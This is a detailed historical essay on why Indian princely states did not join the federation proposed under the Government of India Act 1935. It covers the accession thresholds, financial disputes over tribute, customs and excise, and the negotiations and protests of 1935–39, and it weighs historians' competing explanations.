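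Rulers who joined early would have gained some extra influence. If rulers entitled to 52 of the states' 104 Council seats had joined, leaving 52 empty, their appointees could have chosen up to 26 more members, each for one year at a time. The states would then have had 78 of 234 members, or a third of the chamber. This right was to last for twenty years, as long as at least a tenth of the states' seats remained empty because rulers had not joined.

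### Working out the threshold

The First Schedule gave each state's seats and population. It put the total population of the states at 78,981,912, so the rulers who joined needed to represent at least half that number, or 39,490,956 people.

| State | Council seats | Assembly seats | Population | Share of the states' population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 5 | 16 | 14,436,148 | 18.3% |
| Mysore | 3 | 7 | 6,557,302 | 8.3% |
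| Travancore | 2 | 5 | 5,095,973 | 6.5% |
| Kashmir | 3 | 4 | 3,646,243 | 4.6% |
| Gwalior | 3 | 4 | 3,523,070 | 4.5% |
| All five | 16 | 36 | 33,258,736 | 42.1% |
| Needed to begin | 52 | no requirement | 39,490,956 | 50% |

These five states had most of the population the federation needed, falling 6,232,220 people short, but less than a third of the Council seats it needed. Other combinations of states had the same problem.

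| States joining | Council seats | Share of the states' population | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight most populous | 23 | 51.2% | Population only |
| All 18 with more than one Council seat | 43 | 65.5% | Population only |
| All 23 with 17 guns or more, except Hyderabad | 44 | 50.2% | Population only |
| Every state except Hyderabad | 99 | 81.7% | Both |

The federation could have started with as few as 27 states: the 18 with more than one Council seat and nine with one seat each. Where a group of states shared a seat, that seat also counted towards the 52 required if at least half the group's rulers joined.

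It took fewer states to prevent the federation than to form it. If the eight most populous had stayed out, the others would have had only 38.5 million people, too few to meet the population requirement even if they had all joined. Blocking the federation through the seat requirement alone would have taken at least 28 states.

Ashton argues that the federation could have begun without Hyderabad if every other state with a salute of 17 guns or more had joined. These 23 states met the population condition, but by only 154,071 people. If any of them except Karauli, the smallest, had refused, the rest would have fallen below the required half of the population.

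They were also eight Council seats short. Ashton used a version of the 1932 Round Table Conference formula, under which half of the *states* with their own places in the upper house had to join. There were 44 such states, so his 23 would have been enough, but the Act required half of the *seats*.

Ashton is still right that the federation did not need Hyderabad. The 23 states could have reached 52 seats with eight more states that had one seat each, such as Bhavnagar, Junagadh, Nawanagar, Alwar, Rampur, Benares, Cooch Behar and Kapurthala. These 31 states had 55 per cent of the states' population. But Hyderabad's absence would have left much less room for other refusals, because the federation would have needed states with 61 per cent of the remaining states' population.

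### Tributes and customs

Some states had more to lose financially than others. In 1932, according to Ashton, states paid Britain Rs 74 lakhs (about £555,000) in tribute. Some payments acknowledged British supremacy, and others replaced an old duty to provide troops or paid for British protection. Mysore alone paid Rs 24½ lakhs (about £184,000), a third of the total.

The states that paid tribute wanted immediate relief from it. Under the Act, Britain could pass the money on to the federation, so Mysore might have continued to make a special payment towards the federal government that some other members did not make. Mysore's chief minister, Sir Mirza Ismail, had said that the state would not join unless Britain cancelled the whole tribute. In February 1932 Willingdon complained that Ismail had virtually "put a pistol at our heads".

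The British government was worried about federal finances and wanted to reduce the states' tributes only as fast as it could let the provinces keep the proceeds of their income tax. Sir John Davidson's committee on the states' finances calculated that this would take twenty years. It recommended immediate relief only on the part of any tribute that exceeded five per cent of a state's revenue, which would still have left Mysore paying more than Rs 17 lakhs.

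When Britain accepted a state's Instrument, Section 147 of the Act allowed it to agree to phase out the state's tribute over a period of up to twenty years. The reductions could not begin until the provinces began receiving their share of income tax. The King kept a separate power to cancel a tribute at any time, but a ruler could not insist that he use it.

Britain would also subtract the value of a state's financial privileges, which the Act called immunities, from the tribute it could cancel. These included free postage for official letters, untaxed salt, and the rights to issue currency notes and collect customs duties at a port. If a state paid Rs 10 lakhs in tribute and had immunities worth Rs 4 lakhs, Britain could agree to cancel only Rs 6 lakhs. The ruler could avoid this deduction by giving up the immunities when he joined.

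Customs were the most valuable immunity. In 1932 the states kept just over Rs 182 lakhs in customs revenue, or nearly £1.4 million. Nawanagar kept Rs 44 lakhs, Bhavnagar Rs 30 lakhs, Kashmir Rs 23 lakhs, and Travancore and Cochin Rs 12 lakhs each. Nawanagar and Bhavnagar, which together had fewer than a million people, kept as much in customs as all the states paid in tribute.

Davidson's committee recognised that rulers valued their right to collect customs duties both for the money and as a sign of sovereignty. But it thought that a member of a federation could hardly keep customs revenue for itself. The government's India committee agreed, and considered leaving out states with this right rather than admitting them on such favourable terms. In 1934 a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament recommended that states with ports should keep duties only on goods consumed in their own territories,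 which would have been a serious loss for Nawanagar.

The Government of India Act 1935 required a ruler's Instrument of Accession to contain whatever details Britain needed to value his immunities, but it left Britain to decide which ones he could keep. Britain and the princes bargained over these immunities, and over excise duties on matches and sugar, until 1939.

Joining could also bring new costs. The federation could not collect corporation tax in a state for the first ten years. After that, a ruler could pay an equivalent sum instead, so that federal officials would not ask companies in his state for information. If the federal legislature added a surcharge to income tax, a state where the federation did not collect income tax would have to make a matching contribution.

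These disputes affected the chance of meeting the threshold. Mysore and the five states with the largest customs revenues had 12 Council seats and 17.4 million people between them, or 22 per cent of the states' population. If all six had refused to join over money and Hyderabad had also stayed out, the federation would have needed states with 84 per cent of the remaining population.

### What the Governor-General would control

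The federation would have had Indian ministers, but they would not have controlled all its affairs. The Governor-General would have run defence and most foreign relations "in his discretion", meaning he did not have to take ministers' advice. On certain other matters, called his special responsibilities, ministers could advise him but he would make the decision. One of these responsibilities was to protect the rights of the states and "the rights and dignity" of their rulers. The provincial governors had the same duty.

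The Governor-General had strong powers to carry out his responsibilities. He chose the ministers and could dismiss them. He could issue temporary laws, pass permanent ones without the legislature's agreement, and take over most of the federal government if he thought it could no longer function under the 1935 Act. He also had the final say on whether a matter was for him or the ministers to decide.

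The Act also shielded the rulers from criticism in the federal legislature. The Governor-General had to make rules requiring members to get his consent before discussing a ruler's personal conduct. Members could generally discuss a state's affairs only on subjects that its ruler had handed over to the federation. They could not debate what the federation paid towards the Crown's dealings with the states.

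The Governor-General's powers might well have reassured the rulers, since he could use them to restrain a government led by Congress. But whenever he used his own judgment, he was under the control of the Secretary of State in London, so the rulers would have been relying on future British governments to take their side.

Paramountcy would also have survived. The Act separated the office of Governor-General from that of the Crown's representative in dealings with the states, though one man could hold both. Section 285 left the Crown's rights over a state unchanged, except for the powers its ruler gave up in his Instrument. The princes who had supported federation to limit British interference would not have achieved that aim by joining. The Crown's representative could require the Governor-General to provide troops to help him carry out his duties towards the states.

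### The Federal Court and the Governor-General

The Act protected a ruler's rights in two ways, and which one applied depended largely on what he had put in his Instrument.

| | Federal Court | Governor-General |
|---|---|---|
| Rights covered | The limits on federal power in the Instrument | The state's other rights, including treaty rights outside the Instrument |
| Who would decide | Judges, with an appeal to the Privy Council in London | The Governor-General, under the Secretary of State |
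| What a ruler could obtain | A declaration of the legal position | Whatever action the Governor-General thought right |
| Could the ruler insist on a decision? | Yes, if the dispute was within the court's powers | No |

Suppose Nawanagar had accepted federal customs laws on condition that it kept a certain amount of revenue. If the federation had then taken that money, the ruler could have gone to the Federal Court, because the dispute would have been about the terms of his Instrument of Accession.

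If the ruler of Nawanagar had left customs out of his accession and relied on Britain's 1917 assurance about his port, the Federal Court could still have declared that federal customs laws did not apply in his state. But the federation could have damaged his trade without applying any law there, by tightening the customs barrier on its own side of the border. He would then have had to ask the Governor-General to protect him.

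The Federal Court protected federal subjects, and it could also stop the federation from claiming a subject that a ruler had never given it. Ashton's description of the court as protecting federal subjects but not non-federal rights is therefore slightly too simple. The more serious gap was that the court could not make the federation or the Crown honour a treaty promise outside the Instrument of Accession. It could hear a state's disputes with the federation, a province or another state, but not with the Crown as paramount power. The Act therefore lacked the binding tribunal that Bikaner and Bhopal had wanted for their disputes with Britain.

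The bill left out the treaties, as Hoare said the princes had wished. This avoided the risk of an unfavourable judgment, but it also meant that the Federal Court could not enforce them. A ruler who wanted the court to protect a treaty right had to write that right into his Instrument of Accession, which Britain could refuse to accept.

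## Why did the negotiations of 1935 to 1939 end in refusal?

On 12 June 1939 a conference of princes and ministers at Bombay unanimously declared Britain's final terms for federation unacceptable. Arguments over money had held up the negotiations for years, but by 1939 the rulers were more worried about whether Britain would protect them. Since late 1937, protests linked to Congress had spread through the states, and British governors in the provinces had been reluctant to use their powers to help. The rulers concluded that the Governor-General would be no readier to defend their treaty rights inside a federation, and the Secretary of State privately shared their doubts.

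### Whether to press the rulers

In September 1935 Arthur Lothian, the additional Political Secretary to the Government of India, proposed asking the rulers to join the federation straight away, because he wanted a commitment before the bargaining over details began. (He was not the Lord Lothian who had chaired the franchise committee in 1932.) Under his plan, as Ashton describes it, political officers would show each ruler a draft Instrument of Accession, ask him to federate on that basis, and invite him to list any limitations he wanted. London and Delhi would examine the list and send him a final version to sign.

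Sir Richard Carter, a senior official at the India Office, thought this "a trifle crude". His colleagues proposed almost the opposite order. The Secretary of State and the Viceroy would decide which limitations they could accept, and the states' lawyers would go through a draft in London. The rulers would comment on it, officials would write standard limitations for different classes of state, and the rulers would comment again. Nobody would ask a ruler whether he meant to join until the end, when enough accessions "seemed assured".

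Lothian objected that it was pointless to fix standard limitations before finding out what the states wanted. He thought even the rulers who disliked federation saw it as inevitable, but would become more critical the longer they waited. The India Office made small changes. Rulers would have six months to list their limitations, without committing themselves, and could not send ministers to London for further talks. Lothian accepted this in February 1936, after five months of correspondence.

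The India Office was cautious partly because the Conservative diehards had accused officials of bullying the princes in 1933. The Marquess of Zetland, who had succeeded Hoare as Secretary of State, did not want to face that charge again. His officials also believed that patience would work better than pressure. One of them, Patrick, told Lothian that the princes might "swim into the net of their own accord". The officials thought a ruler who stayed out would in time see that he was better off inside, because he would have no voice in all-India matters while the central government listened more and more to British Indian politicians.

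Both plans had an obvious weakness. Lothian expected rulers to commit before they knew the terms, which Willingdon had told Hoare in 1933 they would not do. The India Office expected them to become more afraid of staying out than of joining, and its plan also gave their lawyers plenty of time. According to *On the edge of the abyss* (Copland, 1997), the officials who drafted the standard Instrument knew that the princes could use its complexity to delay, though the general mood in 1935 was cautiously optimistic.

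### The Viceroy's three emissaries

Lord Linlithgow, who became Viceroy in April 1936, had chaired the parliamentary committee on the reforms and wanted to inaugurate the federation during his term. He was appalled that the Political Department's timetable left six months between stages, and he cut most of the intervals to three months. The draft Instrument was due in the spring but did not reach India until August. The India Office was relying on advice from the princes' lawyers, who worked on federation in their spare time.

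Linlithgow thought of calling the rulers together, but he feared that "one or two voluble individuals" would alarm the rest. He did not want to leave the job to the political officers either, because he thought most of them knew very little about federation. He sent the senior officers the 1935 Act to read during the monsoon and chose three emissaries from the political service. Courtenay Latimer went to Baroda, Gujarat and the Deccan, Francis Wylie to Kashmir, Rajputana and the Punjab, and Lothian to Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Cochin and Central India.

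This arrangement made it harder for the rulers to bargain as a group. The catalogue entry for the Foreign and Political Department's *Recommendation of the Ministers Conference held at Bombay* (1936) mentions correspondence about collective talks between the emissaries and the Chamber or groups of states. The government decided to treat the discussions as informal talks between the emissaries and the rulers, and refused to extend the deadline for the states' final replies.

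Linlithgow wanted the emissaries to tell rulers on the spot how far the government would go on certain financial questions. Zetland stopped this, calling the princes "shy birds" who might take fright if they felt pushed. The emissaries could therefore explain the draft but had no authority to bargain over it. When they set out in October 1936, Linlithgow told them that he hoped to see the federation working by 1 April 1938. In November, R. A. Butler, the Under-Secretary, told the Commons that they were to discuss the rulers' difficulties with the Act and the reservations the rulers had in mind (Hansard, 1936).

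In November Wylie reported that none of the rulers he had visited showed any practical understanding of the Act. All feared that federal officials whom they could not control would flood into their states. The Maharaja of Patiala walked out of the room more than once, leaving his legal adviser to continue, and Wylie could see "how much he hates the whole thing". Patiala wanted 40 limitations.

The Maharaja of Bikaner, who had made the princes' offer in London six years earlier, wanted 116. He greeted everything Wylie told him with "scorn and derision". Wylie did not take this very seriously because he believed most other Rajputana rulers regarded Bikaner as "an out-of-date windbag". Ashton says Wylie remained generally optimistic and thought the rulers' limitations "not excessively serious or numerous". But Wylie wrote those words in November, several weeks before he sent his reports on Patiala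 and Bikaner.

V. P. Menon, an Indian official who worked on constitutional reform for the government in these years, writes in *The Story of the Integration of the Indian States* (1956) that the rulers asked whether they would be safer inside the federation than outside it, not whether it would benefit India as a whole. A ruler who joined could never leave, and nobody could predict how the Federal Court would interpret the constitution or how a federal government would use its powers. The ruler therefore had to protect himself in his Instrument of Accession before he signed it. On this reasoning, a long list of limitations was a sensible precaution, and a ruler who wanted to join might make one as easily as a ruler who did not.

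### Mysore's price and Hyderabad's

In Mysore, Sir Mirza Ismail repeated to Lothian that the state would join only if its whole tribute was cancelled. Lothian's assistant, J. Raisman of the finance department, suggested that this might be possible if Mysore gave up its free postage and its revenue from duties on matches and sugar. The suggestion was practical, but the emissaries had no authority to make it. Zetland worried that the other states would hear of it and expect similar bargains.

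The Nizam of Hyderabad wanted to keep his own currency and postal system, and substantial control over his railways. He also wanted Britain to guarantee to protect his dynasty, using only troops from peoples not politically hostile to his government. He asked to go on employing Arabs and Africans in his own army and police. According to Menon, he also expected satisfaction over Berar, the territory he had been disputing with Britain in 1925.

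The Nizam's advisers admitted that these demands did not fit other countries' ideas of a federation. They argued that a federation's members had to yield where people strongly desired unity, but that the Indian states had no such desire and would not give up their separate identities.

Sir Akbar Hydari also faced opposition at home. The Mulkis, native Hyderabadis whose slogan was "Hyderabad for the Hyderabadis", already resented British paramountcy and did not want the state to lose any more independence. They distrusted Hydari, who was an outsider and had supported federation in London. Lothian doubted that he could "deliver the goods".

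All three emissaries had submitted their final reports by the end of February 1937. In April Butler described the rulers' lists of limitations as a preliminary to negotiations, according to Hansard (1937). Britain still had not asked any ruler whether he would join.

### The argument over matches and sugar

In May 1937 Zetland talked to several rulers visiting England. He concluded, in Menon's account, that Linlithgow was dealing with "unwilling sellers" and was therefore tempted to offer too much. A concession might matter little in one state but damage the federation if every state received it. Zetland wanted to decide the most Britain could concede on each subject, then make each major state a single offer covering everything. Linlithgow believed that most rulers were reluctantly accepting the inevitable, and he feared that a pause would give the determined opponents time to win them over.

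The hardest disputes were about taxes. In 1934 the Government of India had imposed excise duties on matches and sugar. To stop lightly taxed goods from the states flooding British India, it made agreements with the producing states, which charged duty at the British Indian rate. All the revenue from matches, in British India and the states, went into a common pool and was shared according to population. Each state kept the duty it collected on sugar.

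Almost every state received a share of the match pool, even if it had no match factory, and Mysore also had a useful income from sugar. The duties on matches and sugar were both on the federal list. If a ruler accepted them without limitation, the federal legislature could decide how much of the revenue his state received.

In August 1937 Linlithgow told Zetland that the states would not join the federation unless they could keep their existing revenues from the taxes in question. He proposed what officials called the status quo principle, under which a state would accept federal control of a tax but keep the money it already received from it. He wanted to apply this to the taxes on matches, sugar and salt, to corporation tax, and to the customs duties of states with ports. He expected that Parliament would have to amend the 1935 Act.

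The Government of India had already been generous over customs. In 1936, against the advice of the parliamentary committee that Linlithgow had chaired, it let states with ports keep some of the duty on goods that went on into British India. Nawanagar's limit rose from the Rs 2 lakhs a year imposed in 1927 to Rs 5 lakhs (about £37,500), and each of the other port states could keep up to Rs 2 lakhs a year.

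Linlithgow knew that an amendment would revive the quarrel in Parliament and strengthen the belief in British India that the scheme favoured the princes, but he thought the alternatives were worse. If Britain postponed federation, it would face the same demands later, and rulers who had seen one scheme fail would ask for more. He also rejected the India Office's belief that the rulers would join voluntarily. They would accept an immediate loss of revenue only if they feared the consequences of staying out, and he saw no sign of that fear.

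Zetland replied in October that Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, was very unwilling to introduce a bill that might divide the Conservatives again. Menon adds that Zetland thought the plan unfair to British India, and would not ask Parliament for amendments unless he was sure they would bring the rulers into the federation. In November Zetland suggested a "sliding scale" for matches and sugar, under which the states would lose the revenue gradually.

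Suppose a state had received Rs 10 lakhs from the two duties in 1936–37, the year Linlithgow proposed to use as the standard. It could have kept up to that amount every year permanently under his plan, but under Zetland's it would have kept less each time the scale moved, and eventually nothing.

Zetland gave way in June 1938, but only over matches and sugar. He let the customs arrangements of 1936 continue for the time being but refused to make them permanent, and he treated salt and corporation tax similarly. He insisted that there be no more major concessions. Parliament did not have to amend the Act after all, because a ruler could write the arrangement into his Instrument as a limitation. Linlithgow had pointed this out in February, so the bill that worried Chamberlain had been unnecessary for the last four months of the argument.

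Menon blames the Political Department for encouraging the rulers' demands. He complains that it dwelt on what they would lose by joining and showed "a tendency to give in to the rulers all along the line". This may fairly describe the advice officials gave in Delhi, but the rulers obtained much less than Menon implies. Linlithgow had proposed to let them keep the revenue from five kinds of tax, and after ten months London had agreed to two.

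Linlithgow also wanted to push the rulers harder. In January 1937 he asked Zetland to let him "take a few risks", short of threats or unfair pressure. Zetland advised caution because Churchill was looking for evidence that officials were pressing the princes. Lancashire cotton merchants and the Chamber of Shipping were also turning against federation, which they feared would damage their trade with India.

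### Protest in the states

Congress had officially left political struggles in the states to the people who lived there. In August 1935 its Working Committee supported responsible government in the states but offered only "moral and friendly influence". Kamaladevi, a critic of the leadership from within the party, called this an "appeal to nobody". Jawaharlal Nehru, who became Congress president in April 1936, was more sympathetic to such critics. With his written support, N. S. Hardiker, who led Congress in the Karnataka region of Bombay, recruited members across the border in Mysore.

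A civil disobedience campaign began in Mysore in October 1937. That month the All-India Congress Committee resolved that all Congressmen should give moral and material support to such campaigns. This alarmed Gandhi and the party's more conservative leaders, who feared that they would have to start civil disobedience in British India as well. Congress compromised at its annual session at Haripura in February 1938. Its existing committees in the states could continue but could not act in its name without the Working Committee's permission.

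The leaders of the All-India States' People's Conference took this to mean that they could still set up new committees, and the protests spread. They reached Hyderabad, Kashmir and Travancore, but the small states of the Deccan and Orissa were much less able to cope. In Ranpur, in Orissa, the violence culminated in the murder of Major Bazalgette, the British political agent, in January 1939. The same month the ruler of Aundh, in the Deccan, introduced a constitution that let an assembly dismiss his ministers. Linlithgow was horrified, because he feared that other small states would hurry to make terms with Congress.

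The best-known dispute took place at Rajkot, a small state in Kathiawar. *The Viceroy At Bay* (Glendevon, 1971), a biography of Linlithgow by his son, describes it in detail. In December 1938 the ruler agreed to appoint a committee on reforms, with three of his officers and seven members recommended by the Congress leader Vallabhbhai Patel. He then accepted only three of Patel's nominees. Gandhi accused him of breaking his word and began a fast on 3 March 1939.

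Linlithgow persuaded both men to refer the agreement to Sir Maurice Gwyer, the Chief Justice of India, who decided in Gandhi's favour. Gandhi had meanwhile promised seats on the committee to Rajkot's landlords and Muslims, and found he could not keep the promise without losing his majority. He gave up the struggle and publicly apologised for the trouble he had caused. The episode embarrassed Gandhi, but it can hardly have reassured other princes, because the Viceroy had responded to a Congress attack on a ruler by sending the dispute to arbitration, which the ruler lost.

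### What Congress wanted

The princes and most British observers thought Congress had organised the protests to gain control of the future federation. If Congress could force the rulers to hold elections for their seats in the federal lower house, it might win enough of those seats for a majority. Muhammad Ali Jinnah, the leader of the Muslim League, made the same accusation in December 1938. He called Congress's policy in the states "a camouflage" for winning a majority at the centre, according to *Mahatma*, a biography of Gandhi.

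Ashton thinks this was a mistake. He argues that the protests grew out of a struggle within Congress, in which dissidents such as Hardiker used the states to build their own support while the leaders tried to restrain them. Linlithgow gave the King a similar explanation in early 1939, saying that the attack was so intense partly because Subhas Bose had defied Gandhi over the Congress presidency and both factions wanted to distract attention from their quarrel.

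Still, Congress leaders clearly wanted elected members from the states. The Haripura session had declared that Congress could accept only a federation in which the states had as much democratic freedom as the rest of India. In April 1938, Glendevon reports, Gandhi told Linlithgow that the states must accept the principle of election or Congress would do more than grumble. Ashton explains well how the protests began and why the leaders found them hard to control. But the rulers had good reason to think that Congress would use any success in the states to change the federation.

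Linlithgow could not satisfy both the princes and Congress. The Liberal leader Sir Tej Bahadur Sapru warned him early in 1938 that trying to democratise the states too quickly would frighten the princes off. Linlithgow told G. D. Birla, an industrialist close to Gandhi, that insisting on elections would probably delay federation for twenty years.

The states' subjects also had grievances of their own. In March 1939 Linlithgow privately told sixteen leading rulers that the prospect of federation had not caused the unrest. He regarded the unrest as part of a movement for individual rights that stretched from Egypt to China, and told them that "the old order has gone for ever".

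### Why the protests did not drive the rulers into federation

By the India Office's reasoning, rulers under attack from Congress should have been keener to join the federation, because it offered them seats in the federal legislature and the Governor-General's protection. But they could already judge that protection by how a similar safeguard was working in the provinces.

The provincial part of the Act came into force in April 1937, after elections in which Congress won clear majorities in six of the eleven provinces. The governors had special powers to protect the states and could have used them to stop people from entering the states to stir up protest, but they were reluctant to do so. Ashton found that the governors of five Congress provinces were convinced their ministers would resign if they did.

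The rulers concluded that a Governor-General would face the same choice once the federation had Indian ministers, and that he might decide not to protect a ruler's treaty rights if doing so meant losing his government. They therefore asked for each Instrument of Accession to include a full schedule of the ruler's treaty rights, so that the Federal Court could enforce them.

The government knew of this objection before it made its final offer. In September and October 1938 it showed the terms to ministers from Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda, Gwalior, Travancore, Cochin, Patiala and Kolhapur. Only D. A. Surve of Kolhapur was fully satisfied. Ismail agreed that Mysore would give up its postal and salt privileges in return for relief from its tribute, but he wanted Britain to carry out the bargain before the federation began. Hydari warned that the Nizam would find it a "profound shock" to learn that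 federal officers would administer federal subjects in Hyderabad.

These were points of detail, but every minister except Surve also said the terms did not adequately protect treaty rights outside federal control. The government made no changes.

### The final offer and the Bombay conference

According to Hansard (1939), Linlithgow sent the offer to the rulers at the end of January 1939 and gave them six months to reply; Glendevon's date of November 1938 is too early. Zetland had wanted to publish the terms at the same time, so that the princes would take the public blame if they refused. Linlithgow persuaded him to wait, arguing that hostile criticism would give the princes an excuse to decline before they had studied the details. The Auckland Star's *Indian Federation* (1939) reported Linlithgow's promise that neither he nor the British government would press the rulers to decide either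 way.

The British did begin to press the princes about how they governed. In December 1938 a minister had told the Commons that the government would not hinder democratic reforms in the states but was not urging the princes to make them (Hansard, 1938). But in March 1939 Linlithgow told the Chamber's members to live in their states, limit their personal spending, provide popular institutions and deal with their subjects' grievances. He also assured them that Britain would stand by its treaties.

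In April a committee of ministers under Hydari reported that the standard Instrument was unacceptable without better protection for treaty rights outside the federation. A conference at Gwalior supported the committee's findings. More than 50 princes met at Bombay in June, along with about 50 representatives of absent rulers and about 100 other ministers and secretaries, according to Hansard. On 12 June they resolved that the terms were "fundamentally unsatisfactory" for the reasons the Hydari committee had given.

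Ashton dates this decision to June in one passage and to April in two others. The text of the resolution in Hansard shows that 12 June is correct. A later answer in Hansard confirms that the Hydari committee met in April.

The conference was careful not to reject federation altogether. It recorded its belief that Britain could not intend "to close the door", and Ashton thinks the princes expected a better offer. The Spectator's *A Check to Federation* (1939) also judged that they objected to this Instrument and might accept a revised one. It noted that the conference was not fully representative and that some princes had already said they intended to join. But Anthony Muirhead, the Under-Secretary of State, told the Commons a week later that Britain had offered no prospect of substantial change.

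Glendevon attributes the refusal mainly to fear of Congress, and reports that Mysore's representative at Bombay told Zetland the same. Menon puts more weight on the rulers' concern for their revenue and sovereignty. That concern explains their long lists of limitations in 1937, but by 1939 Britain had met some of their financial demands and they were still refusing.

Akins argues in *The All-India Federation, or the first failed accession* that the princes opposed any change that might threaten their direct relationship with the Crown, from which they derived their sovereignty. A federation under British Indian politicians would have come between them and the British government. This fits the Nizam's attitude well, but it does not fully explain why the rulers asked in 1939 for a court to enforce their treaty rights. They wanted one because they no longer trusted the Crown's representative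 to enforce those rights.

### What the British did not tell the rulers

The Nizam still wanted Britain to guarantee the defence of Hyderabad. In March 1939, the same month as Linlithgow's assurance to the Chamber, Sir Findlater Stewart, the most senior official at the India Office, wrote that Britain could not give the Nizam the guarantee he needed. It could promise only to fulfil its treaty obligations "if it could". Stewart advised against telling the Nizam this, because it would be a "confession of weakness" and the Nizam would regard it as an "empty promise" anyway. Stewart thought it better to say nothing about treaty rights outside the federation.

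On 17 July, five weeks after the Bombay conference, Zetland wrote to Linlithgow about the rulers' fears. The British had told them that the Governor-General was their only possible safeguard, and that they must rely on Britain's good faith and its ability to honour the treaties. "We share their doubts," he admitted, "even if we do not say so".

Ashton's comment that the British had been "less than honest" seems mild. Officials had told Zetland that they could not protect the treaty rights in the way the princes wanted, and he may have been right to believe them. But he was asking the rulers to make an irreversible decision based on a safeguard he himself doubted. If they had known this, they might have refused more firmly or tried harder to reach their own settlement with Indian politicians while Britain was still there to oversee it.

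### The suspension of September 1939

Linlithgow had asked permission to put pressure on the princes before they met at Bombay. The government in London refused because it had promised Churchill and the other diehards not to pressure the princes. The diehards were themselves doing their best to persuade the princes to stay out of the federation. On 4 August Muirhead renewed the promise in the Commons, according to Hansard.

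In July Linlithgow proposed another concession, which was to write the customs rights of the states with ports into their Instruments. He hoped this would win those states over and "turn the tide strongly in favour of federation", but he could not guarantee it, and Zetland turned him down. On 21 August Linlithgow told the Standing Committee that if the princes held together in the federal legislature, no party could afford to ignore them. The argument was reasonable, but the princes had not held together for long at any time since 1930.

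By the outbreak of war, Glendevon writes, the rulers who had said they were ready to join accounted for 20 of the 52 seats required and 11 million of the 39 million people. Some of them had made protection of their treaty rights a condition. (Glendevon describes them as nearly two-fifths of the states, but his figures show that they had nearly two-fifths of the *seats* the federation needed, and less than a third of the population.)

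On 11 September 1939, eight days after Britain declared war on Germany, Linlithgow addressed the central legislature. His speech, included in the debates of the upper house, the Council of State (1940), was almost entirely about the war. Near the end he announced that the government had "no choice but to hold in suspense" its preparations for federation, though federation remained its objective. According to Glendevon, the princes were relieved.

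## Could the federation have been established?

When Linlithgow suspended the preparations in September 1939, the rulers who were ready to join held 20 of the 52 seats required. Historians disagree about whether an earlier or firmer approach would have won over enough of the others. It might have done, especially before protests spread through the states in late 1937, but the evidence is weaker than Ashton, the main advocate of this view, suggests.

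Congress and the Muslim League both opposed the federation scheme. Neither could have stopped the federation from starting, because the provinces would have entered automatically, but they could have made it very hard to run, and it might not have lasted.

### The quarrel over delay

After the war, the men who had run Indian policy argued about why the princes had received no offer until 1939. Irwin, by then Lord Halifax, wrote in his memoirs that the India Office was not to blame. Hoare, by then Lord Templewood, maintained that the princes would have joined if Parliament had passed the Act in 1933 instead of 1935.

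Arthur Lothian, whose plan for a quick approach London had rejected, set out to clear the Government of India of blame. According to Ashton, Halifax conceded in October 1957 that he would not have exonerated the India Office so completely if he had known of its correspondence with Delhi. In a 1962 note, Lothian called Hoare "altogether dishonest" because he had learned that Zetland, in a draft of his memoirs, blamed Hoare for vetoing Delhi's plan. Sir Norman Brook, the Cabinet Secretary, had persuaded Zetland to drop the passage as too controversial.

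Ashton infers that Hoare probably originated the idea that the princes would join voluntarily if nobody hurried them. This is possible, but Lothian was defending his own side, and he was writing in 1962 about a passage that Zetland never published. Hoare had also left the India Office in June 1935. Even if he did veto Lothian's plan that autumn, this would hardly explain why London and Delhi later spent ten months arguing over matches and sugar.

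However, the case against the India Office does not depend on Hoare. Patrick, one of its officials, told Lothian in September 1935 that the office wanted "to postpone early action on the accession problem". Delhi also caused some of the delay. It had the emissaries' final reports by the end of February 1937, but Linlithgow did not send Zetland his conclusions until August.

### What an earlier offer would have contained

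Ashton argues that most of the rulers, including all the major ones except the Nizam of Hyderabad, would have agreed to join if Britain had asked them before the protests began. They refused in 1939 because they did not trust Britain to protect their treaty rights, and he thinks this distrust came from the protests. He adds that the offer was otherwise so favourable that they would have struggled to find another reason to refuse.

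Ashton considers Hyderabad a hopeless case, because the Nizam hoped to obtain the port of Masulipatam on the Madras coast and make his state viable on its own. Ashton's source for this is a file from 1945, but the Nizam had been interested in a port on that coast since at least 1930. Many British observers thought the smaller states would follow Hyderabad. Ashton doubts this, since the Nizam was unpopular with other princes. He thinks the smaller states might just as easily have followed Mysore or Baroda.

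The difficulty with Ashton's argument is that the favourable offer took years to produce.

| Date | Financial terms Britain had approved | What rulers could see of British protection |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1936 | Gradual relief from tribute; nothing settled on port customs, matches or sugar | No Congress ministries yet |
| Early 1937 | Limited customs revenue for states with ports; still nothing on matches or sugar | Congress had won the provincial elections but had not taken office |
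| June 1938 | States could also keep their existing revenue from matches and sugar | Protests in several states, which governors were reluctant to restrain |
| January 1939 | The same | Wider protests, and the murder of a British political agent in Orissa |

Ashton in effect combines the financial terms of 1938 with the political calm of 1936. Linlithgow told Zetland in August 1937 that the states would not join if they lost revenue, and if he was right, an offer early in 1937 would have failed over money. Britain could have made the financial concession sooner, because the Act already allowed a ruler to write it into his Instrument of Accession. But London would have had to agree in 1936 to something it resisted until June 1938.

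The rulers were also worried about their treaty rights before the protests began. In 1932 the Chamber had made protecting those rights a condition of joining. The protests made this worry much more urgent, but rulers could have refused to join on similar grounds in 1936.

The best evidence for Ashton's view would be written statements from major rulers in 1936 or 1937 that they were willing to sign. Few such statements exist, because London had forbidden the emissaries to ask. Francis Wylie's optimistic first report is much weaker evidence.

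Hoare's version has a different weakness. If Parliament had passed the whole Act in 1933, the provincial elections would probably also have been held about two years earlier. Congress ministries and protests in the states might have followed sooner, and the rulers could have faced much the same choice in 1937 as they did in 1939.

### How close the threshold was

The population and seat figures give Ashton's view more support. The rulers who were ready by September 1939 had 11 million subjects. The Nizam cannot have been one of them, since Hyderabad alone had over 14 million. Excluding Hyderabad, the undecided states had about 53.5 million people and 79 seats. To establish the federation, Britain had to win over states with 28.5 million of those people and 32 of those seats, or just over half of the undecided population and two-fifths of the undecided seats. This would have been difficult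 after the Bombay resolution, but it was conceivable.

Linlithgow's last proposal, to guarantee the customs rights of states with ports, would not have been enough by itself to establish the federation. Even if it had won over Nawanagar, Bhavnagar, Travancore and Cochin, and none of them had already been willing to join, the willing states would have had 26 seats and about 18 million people, and many other rulers would still have had to join.

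Some people thought the rulers only needed a push from Britain. Narendra Singh of Sarila, whose father had represented the small states in London, argued this in Times Higher Education's *The maharajas' emasculation* (1998), a review of Ian Copland's history of the princes. He wrote that the middling and small states were "totally in the British grip", and that most would have obeyed if Britain had applied even light pressure. In Bundelkhand, in central India, he recalled, the British Resident's only initiative was a Christmas week of cricket, tennis and squash, meant to help the princes take a united view of federation.

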